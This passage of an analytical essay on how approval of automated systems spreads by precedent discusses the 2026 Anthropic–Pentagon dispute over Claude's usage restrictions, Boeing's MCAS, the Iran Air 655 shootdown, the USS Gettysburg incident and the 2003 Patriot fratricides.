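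On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but noted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and that Lin's ruling remains in effect.

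On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still undecided on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it. The two rulings concern free speech, fair procedure and the government's powers over suppliers, not when an AI model may fire a weapon.

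### Nobody can list every future use

Michael's best point does not depend on the disputed dates. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires, "nor can I predict the future." That is true, and a contract that made officers phone a supplier for each new situation would be dangerous. The terms he inherited also seem poorly suited to an army. By his account, they ran to 25 pages and barred even planning a strike. He also worried about a supplier's power to refuse. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes his fear that the software might stop working mid-operation, at a time when the Pentagon had no other model cleared for classified work.

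The difficulty of foreseeing every use matters much more for a list of permitted uses than for a short list of forbidden ones. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Under those terms, the Pentagon could adopt thousands of unforeseen uses without asking anybody, and would have to anticipate its needs only in those two areas.

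Unpredictability also weakens the case for a blanket permission. If officials can't say what they will use a model for, they can't have checked whether it is fit for those uses, yet "all lawful use" approves them anyway. The government's own lawyers supplied evidence for this reply when they told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were discussing reasons to distrust Anthropic, but the government has conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same worry applies to the models that would replace it.

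The Pentagon's answer is that permission to use a model is not a decision to use it. Michael pointed to the department's own policies and safety tests, which would still apply. If those tests are good, a blanket clause in a contract does little harm, and the disagreement is then about who should do the checking. There is a fair argument that an elected government should do it rather than a private company. But that argument depends on the government's checks being real, and the department's own lawyers say it can't evaluate the models.

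### How a small function on the Boeing 737 MAX grew

Engineers can build the same kind of chain with no politics involved. The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

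Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual turns at high speed. It activated only when both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force of the turn were abnormal, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights also showed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so the new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Boeing also dropped the requirement for turning force, because the low-speed problem occurs without it, and this meant that a single faulty angle sensor could activate MCAS.

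Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", which in aviation means more work for the crew and a smaller safety margin, but not a likely crash. The enlargement did not trigger a new safety assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later explained that this was because the change didn't affect what engineers considered the most critical phase of flight, at higher speeds. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the inspector general of the U.S. Department of Transportation found that Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents detailing the enlargement. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

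That explanation is an argument from precedent. It treats the low-speed version as a milder case of something the FAA had already accepted, but leaves out that the function now had four times the authority and one fewer safeguard. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, so its total effect could exceed 2.5 degrees.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that one angle sensor had been reading 21 degrees too high. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

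A new assessment in 2016 might not have been enough, because the old one had weaknesses. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. In a real failure, the pilots also faced a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. The enlarged MCAS therefore relied on an already weak precedent, and a reviewer who had gone back to the original evidence might have noticed.

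MCAS also somewhat resembles function creep, since a single function grew within one aircraft. The precedent for the larger version was a smaller version of the same function, which may be the easiest kind of precedent to trust.

### What stops a chain

The obvious remedy is a new review whenever the machine, its task or its surroundings change. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets come to differ substantially from those that officials reviewed. Such a rule could have triggered a review of the automatic mode that Patriot units used in Iraq in 2003. But if reviewers compare each version only with the last one they approved, no single change may ever seem substantial, as in the table of weapons. They should also compare it with the first approved version and ask which of the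 original reasons still hold. Congress drew a similar lesson from the 737 MAX, and in December 2020 told the FAA to judge changes to an aircraft by their effect on the whole aircraft.

Expiry dates also help by making advocates persuade an institution to renew a permission, rather than leaving critics to persuade it to withdraw one. Renewal can become routine, as it did with the part of the Patriot Act that let investigators demand business records. Congress gave that part an end date in 2001, then extended it repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020. Still, the 2015 deadline did push Congress into ending the bulk collection of phone records. AI models have a natural expiry date because developers replace them so often. Judge Lin notes in her order that Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. An approval for military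 use could end when the approved model is replaced.

Written limits work best when they describe conditions instead of scenarios, which partly answers Michael. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them, they defend an occupied base or a crewed vessel against an attack too fast or too large for people to handle, and they don't select humans as targets. The Pentagon wrote the first version of this exemption in 2012. The exemption covers a supervised laser that protects a base from a drone swarm while people there sleep, and the drafters didn't have to foresee the swarm for it to apply. It doesn't cover an interceptor in orbit, which would need its own review.

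A limit also has to bind the party that wants to cross it. Just before the February deadline, the Pentagon sent Anthropic new wording that it presented as a compromise. Anthropic objected that the accompanying legal language would allow the safeguards "to be disregarded at will" (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*).

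## Iran Air Flight 655: what the machine decided and what the crew decided

The factual premise is easy to grant for Aegis, because the system can fire by itself. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser fitted with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, not Aegis, decided to fire, after his crew gave him information about the aircraft that conflicted with the data in the ship's own computers. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when machines decide, though someone who knew only that the ship had Aegis might think it does.

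Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is unusually precise because Aegis records what its radar measures and which buttons most of its operators press. Navy analysts extracted this data from the ship's tapes, and Fogarty's team compared it with what the crew remembered.

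### The last seven minutes

At about 7 a.m. local time, a U.S. frigate saw Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and the Vincennes went north to investigate. At 9:45, the Vincennes's helicopter reported that gunboats had fired on it, and at 10:13 the two warships opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

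| Local time | What Aegis recorded about the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, just after take-off | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor announces a possible F-14 fighter |
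| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; an operator later recalls reporting a descent |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Reports of a descent reach the captain, who decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

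The F-14 label came from a stray signal. A transponder sends a coded reply when a radar queries it. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout, but the supervisor saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. His identification unit received replies from one area of sky at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He had left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day let signals travel unusually far.

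The altitude reports are harder to explain. Several crew members remembered the aircraft as descending through about 7,800 feet at about 445 knots, when it was climbing above 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. It passed through 7,800 feet again only while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The ship's radio warnings had given the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so someone aboard was reading out the climb about two minutes before the captain fired.

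The captain, Will Rogers, was mostly watching the gunboats. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment onto the floor. He had refused to fire at 20 miles because the aircraft wasn't sending out fighter radar signals. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, this left Rogers less than a minute to make the final decision.

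Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared those statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three. The crew's account might have been accepted if there had been no tapes.

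### What Aegis did and what it left to people

Aegis found the airliner, tracked it, calculated its course, speed and altitude, and combined its own data with reports from other ships, all automatically. The large screens in front of Rogers showed the aircraft's position on a map, with a label that a crew member had typed. They could not show its altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller displays at individual consoles.

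The crew decided that the aircraft was an F-14, that it was descending and that it meant to attack. They asked the regional commander to agree, pressed the button that authorised firing, and turned the firing key. Crowe wrote in his review that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this remained a matter for human judgment.

The Vincennes also carried two Phalanx guns. One was out of order. The other was in automatic mode, in which it could have fired by itself, but "hold fire" was set, which prevented that.

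The factual premise is therefore false for this engagement. Critics also cannot use the engagement to show that automatic firing is dangerous, because no automatic firing took place.

### Stress, or a reused number?

Fogarty blamed no one for negligence, but he thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. In his view, operators who had already decided that the aircraft was an F-14 made later information fit that belief. One of them, the tactical information coordinator, took every chance to announce the supposed descent on the internal circuit and was reportedly yelling by the end. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed these reports on without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers had moved this officer, his best in air defence, to a post that included radio duty, and the inexperienced officer who replaced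 him was a weak check on the operators.

Events aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provide some support. Its operators thought the same aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and its captain judged it no threat to his ship. But the Sides's crew had an easier decision, because their ship wasn't in a gunfight and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it.

Against this reading, *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes the findings of the Navy medical team that visited the ship, as Rogers later reported them. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most with long experience of the equipment, would misread their displays in the same way. This objection is strong only if they reached their conclusions separately, and Crowe doubted that they had. An operator who hears a colleague shouting that a fighter is diving may later remember seeing it dive.

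Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, proposed that some of the crew were looking at data for a different aircraft. Ships in a group share their radar data and give each aircraft a four-digit track number. The Vincennes labeled Flight 655 as track 4474, while the Sides labeled it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474 to a U.S. Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. In this account, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?", an operator typed in Flight 655's old number, and the answer described the A-6.

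The tapes offer some confirmation. At 10:22 someone at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the console displayed data for an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two operators later gave Flight 655's speed as 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385. Fogarty had ruled out a different mix-up, in which two aircraft share the number 4131, but that doesn't settle whether track 4474 misled anyone.

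This explanation is also open to doubt. Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after that console called it up, before the last reports of a descent. Dotterway also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in an explanation that cleared his crew. At most, the evidence supports the possibility that the reused number produced an early false report, which others then repeated under pressure. If so, both stress and an automatic function of Aegis contributed to the false reports.

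### The display and the people who built it

An operator could have misread the altitude even without confusing track numbers. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare two readings taken at different times. Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator might have mistaken the range, which really was falling, for the altitude.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces this gap in the display to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but RCA left the feature out.

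Ding traces the trouble to the military's "waterfall" process for buying software, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build and test the system. The people who will operate it give most of their feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely, since awkward displays survive, hazards that operators would have noticed go undetected, and known faults go unfixed because it is too late to redesign the system. Jaffe says the Navy's review of the Aegis software specification amounted to a single meeting of a few hours.

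Jaffe was recalling events from decades earlier, but Ding also cites evidence from before the accident. General Accounting Office auditors, who finished their interviews in March 1988, criticised the Aegis tests as unrealistic because crews could roughly predict where the test threats would come from, when they would appear, and what type they would be. Fogarty's recommendations also support the complaint about the displays. He wanted the Navy to reconsider whether to put altitude on the large screens and to consider making the identification unit follow a selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the word "ascending" or "descending".

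How much the buying process raised the risk is harder to establish. Three of Ding's four cases are accidents involving waterfall software, and only the fourth, the software used in the 2021 Kabul airlift, came from a different process. Other Aegis cruisers had the same displays and never shot down an airliner, so although the display made the mistake easier to make, it doesn't explain why this crew made it.

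The evidence for over-trust in automation is weakest aboard the ship. The air defence adviser testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, since he had the correct number in front of him and believed his colleagues instead. The evidence is stronger for the regional commander, who agreed to the engagement partly because of his confidence in Aegis and had no usable data link for checking the ship's reports. People may also have trusted the "F-14" label more because it appeared on the same screen as accurate radar data, even though a person had entered it.

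Roberts describes a harsher account from 1992, in which *Newsweek* accused the Navy of covering up for an overeager captain who had entered Iranian waters. The ship was in Iranian waters, which may help explain the gunfight but doesn't explain the altitude reports.

### Correct data and an unwritten rule

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged" the airliner. An advocate of automation can use that sentence to argue that the machine should decide, because the data were right and the people were wrong. Others use the case as a warning. Ding treats it as a guide to how military AI could fail, and Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts use it in a study where they argue that automated air defences can leave operators with little meaningful control.

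Neither conclusion follows from the shootdown alone. Fogarty was imagining a captain with better information, and a captain can weigh information that no one has written into a rule. A fully automatic Aegis would have needed a rule for deciding whether to fire based on altitude, speed and transponder codes, and what happened to Flight 655 would have depended on that rule.

Suppose the machine had been set to fire at any unidentified aircraft that took off from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship, ignored warnings and came within 10 miles. Flight 655 met all these conditions, so the machine would have shot it down even if all its data were accurate. If the aircraft also had to be descending or sending a military code, the machine would not have fired on Flight 655. But it also would not have fired on a climbing fighter that used a civilian code, and Fogarty found that Iranian military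 aircraft had used all the transponder modes and sometimes followed airline routes. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have acted the same way even if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14.

The first rule might also have done worse than the crews over a longer period. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single air traffic centre in the region in one week that July. Suppose an automatic system misclassified one airliner in 10,000 as an attacker, a rate invented for illustration. If traffic stayed at that level all year and all of it came within range, the system would fire at about nine airliners. To compare the machine fairly with people, the Navy would have to run the proposed rule on recorded flights of airliners and fighters, count both kinds of mistake, and then do the same for real crews.

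### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser shot down an aircraft they should have recognised, and this time some of the ship's information was faulty. The USS Gettysburg was helping to defend the carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December, local time, it fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile exploded. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

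The Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, tagged the two jets as "unknown", and took them for cruise missiles. The ship's system for reading aircraft transponders had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and so had Link 16, the network that ships and jets use to share their positions. The crew on duty didn't know the identification system wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

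As on the Vincennes, the captain decided to fire. But the investigators called this decision "neither responsible nor prudent", while Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had used, whereas the later investigators considered everything available to the captain. By the later standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers.

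U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention software. Yet TWZ reports that Navy officers told reporters the identification fault also affected other types of ship, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. Ding noticed a similar gap in the 1988 inquiry, which never mentions RCA.

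If the crew of the Vincennes had trusted their computers more, they might not have shot down the airliner. On the Gettysburg, an automatic system that relied on the same faulty equipment could have missed the replies that marked the jets as friendly. It might still have identified the jets by their speed and flight path, but only if its designers had planned for the loss of those replies.

Critics can also cite such cases before anyone knows what happened. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three U.S. F-15s. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) called the episode a "chilling reminder" of what can go wrong as AI spreads through the defence industry, while conceding that the cause might never come out. Early reports disagreed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired, and if it was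 a fighter pilot, the incident provides very little evidence about AI.

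## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: automation moved out of its original setting

A Kuwaiti fighter jet, rather than a Patriot battery, probably shot down the three American F-15s in March 2026. The U.S. military's first statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean either. A day later the Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with early reports who pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Janes called the claim uncorroborated, but by May Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the loss as friendly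 fire and names no weapon. New Lines Magazine, aware of the Journal's report, wrote that the "general consensus" pointed to a Patriot. Later reporting points to the jet instead, so the incident shouldn't count as evidence against Patriot.

Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The military calls this fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. The Patriot crews believed their computers, which were wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew didn't use the correct altitude their computers had. The case tests the acceptance and likeness premises together, because Patriot's automatic mode came from an older weapon, and most of the reasons for accepting it in that weapon did not apply over Iraq.

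### A firing logic built for nuclear war

Hawley, the Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode's rules for engaging targets had come from. The engineer replied that the designers had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against long-range ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, and its computer controlled the battle once someone gave permission to start.

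Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a weapon that would have met the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. A single warhead that got through could have destroyed a city, there was very little time, and almost nothing friendly flies at that height. In such a war, Hawley writes, "all bets are off". (Golden Dome, the missile shield planned for space, would be closer to this setting than Patriot ever was.)

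Patriot intercepts targets at much lower altitudes than Safeguard did, where friendly jets, helicopters and airliners also fly. A conventional missile that gets past it can kill many people, but it is far less destructive than a nuclear warhead. Of the reasons for letting Safeguard's computer operate alone, only the shortage of time also applied to Patriot, and it applied mainly to ballistic missiles.

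Hawley's evidence for the transfer is one conversation, which he recounted decades later. But the Army correctly judged early on that the mode didn't suit Patriot's surroundings, and that judgment doesn't depend on his story. Before Patriot entered service in 1984, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode. Studies that Hawley worked on suggested that it was too brittle against ordinary aircraft, and the first guidance to units was not to use it. The Army kept the mode anyway, because it was available from Safeguard and might have helped in some Cold War emergencies.

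Upgrades from 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Firing at Scuds was much closer to Safeguard's job than firing at aircraft. There were stories of close calls in which Patriot had misclassified friendly aircraft, but it shot none down. The Army came out of the war "very full of itself regarding Patriot", in Hawley's words, and then grew complacent and relied on the automatic mode more than it should have.

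Even Patriot's success against the Scuds was doubtful. Hawley declines to judge it, but he cites the physicist Theodore Postol, who gave Congress optical evidence in 1992 that Patriot had missed many of them. Hitting every Scud would still have shown only that the mode could hit missiles. The close calls were better evidence of how it would perform around aircraft, but the Army gave them less weight.

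A 1992 paper by Hawley urged caution with the automatic mode but, by his account, had no effect. The Army later reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes developers and users as having "edged into" the situation of 2003 "by degrees". If he is right, this was precedent creep within a single weapon. The mode's use against Scuds became a reason to trust it in general, and nobody had to explain why the original guidance no longer applied.

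### What an operator could do in each mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a van from which two people run engagements, and a battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the operators can check the computer's label against other information, such as the routes that friendly aircraft are using, and hold fire if they are unsure. In automatic mode, the system fires unless they stop it, so they have to notice a false label and intervene before launch.

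Hawley complained that the automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. An operator might, for example, have wanted the system to keep firing at fast missiles but to wait before firing at anything descending towards a friendly airfield. The accounts of 2003 describe blunter controls. A crew could take its launchers off ready, which stopped all launches, or abort a missile already in flight.

The designers expected operators to deal with whatever the computer couldn't handle. Hawley uses the term "undisciplined automation" for automating functions without working out what that will demand of the operators. Major General Michael Vane, who later asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the operators' day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operator training never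 covered this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and did not test whether they could.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was a little below 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

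The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. The descending Tornado met the stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew queried the aircraft electronically and got no answer. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

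The Tornado's transponder didn't reply because it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had checked it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted friend-or-foe signal, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would not have replied in either mode.

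The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the factors in the accident, meaning that the battery was working without its own links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

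Of the board's findings, its criticism of the software bears most directly on the likeness premise. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make sense if the battery might face any enemy and few friendly aircraft are nearby, but near a busy coalition airfield they made the computer more likely to mistake a returning jet for a missile.

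The Ministry of Defence also reports that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Firing early is good advice against a ballistic missile, because waiting wouldn't change the classification. But this target was a Tornado, and if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified it as its path changed.

Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The British board gives them about a minute, and FlightGlobal, drawing on the U.S. investigation, gives them less than one. Hawley puts it at under 10 seconds, but in a passage about ballistic missiles, which may explain the low figure. The British figure seems the most reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference matters because a minute leaves time for a second look and perhaps a radio call, and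 10 seconds doesn't.

The crew was busy during that minute, though. FlightGlobal reports that it was monitoring up to 50 tracks, that the operators were newly trained, and that the unit had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before. The British board calls the crew fully trained, but says the training focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

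In the British account, the crew decided to fire. Requiring human approval would therefore not obviously have saved the Tornado, because the people who would have given it had already accepted the computer's label. The crew also believed that a missile was coming for them. The people who set the Phalanx to automatic share the danger, which counts in its favour, but sharing the danger can also make people quicker to shoot.

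### The Hornet

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to look again before anything fired. Some units left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing would happen if the computer decided to engage a target. This precaution had the side effect of turning the order to make the launchers ready, which sounds like a preparation, into the order to fire.

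On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the track was false, a product of electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he wanted to be prepared and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired a PAC-3, Patriot's newer interceptor, which switches on its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. There was no missile, and the seeker instead found a U.S. Navy F/A-18C Hornet returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

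The official findings differ somewhat. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigators as writing that the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests its staff meant to fire. The published summary did not explain why the batteries made the mistake.

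In this version the computer mislabelled a real aircraft, whereas in Hawley's it reported a missile that did not exist and the interceptor hit the aircraft by chance. In 2007, ten years before he gave the fuller explanation, Hawley himself described the Hornet as misclassified. Both faults seem to have occurred during the war. A reporter who was in Patriot command posts recalled tracks of missiles that did not exist and others that were friendly aircraft, according to an article held by the AI Incident Database. Once, a technician from the manufacturer, Raytheon, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

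Two batteries that run the same software and suffer the same interference can make the same mistake, so the second battery's matching report may have added much less confirmation than it seemed to.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand unwarranted. He seems right that the board expected a great deal of the director. To abort the shot, the director would have had to realise, while the missile was in the air, that his order had fired a missile, that the target was false and that something friendly was nearby.

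### Nine missiles and two aircraft

In 11 engagements during the war, American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Vane requested an investigation because friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the engagements.

The nine missiles are the best argument for the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. The coalition wanted to hit them at high altitude because it worried that they might carry chemical warheads. A U.S. Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today that Patriot did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because it predicted that they would land where they would do no harm (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).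 The Arms Control Association later noted that the Army's own history, which reports nine successes in nine engagements, does not fully account for the missiles that Patriot did not fire at.

Even Hawley, the mode's most persistent critic, agrees that people could not have made these intercepts by hand. He also thinks that a large salvo would overwhelm operators who tried to supervise each shot closely. Events after White's death support him. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, no more missiles came. One chemical warhead on a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the two mistakes did.

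This case for automation is strong, but narrower than it first looks. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriot had only nine Iraqi missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace. Some parts of an engagement also need more speed than others. No person can calculate an intercept in time, but a person may still have time to approve or reject one that the computer has calculated. The Army later gave crews a setting that requires this consent, so it must have thought consent was practical at least some of the time.

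Restricting automatic fire to certain types of target works only if the computer can reliably tell the types apart. If the Army had kept the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and used people for everything else, that might have helped the Tornado, which the computer had labelled as a different kind of missile. It would not have saved White, because the system engaged his Hornet as a ballistic missile, the type of target for which the case for automatic firing is strongest.

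The acceptance premise therefore holds for Safeguard and, with some doubt about how well the weapon worked, for Patriot against Scuds. The likeness premise fails for 2003. Patriot's automatic mode still had to be fast, but it now operated among thousands of friendly flights, with weak communications and crews whom the Army had taught not to question it.

### Machine, crew or Army?

The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The first was the friend-or-foe system, Mode 4, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. Second, American air defence systems failed to share information, which left a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's displays, software and operating methods were poorly suited to the conditions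 of the war.

Hawley emphasises that last item and the organisation behind it. He says little about transponders and a lot about known classification errors that the Army and its contractors did not fix. Each of the two losses supports a different view. A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's loss, as the British board concluded, but one would probably not have helped White if, as Hawley says, the battery was shooting at a missile that did not exist.

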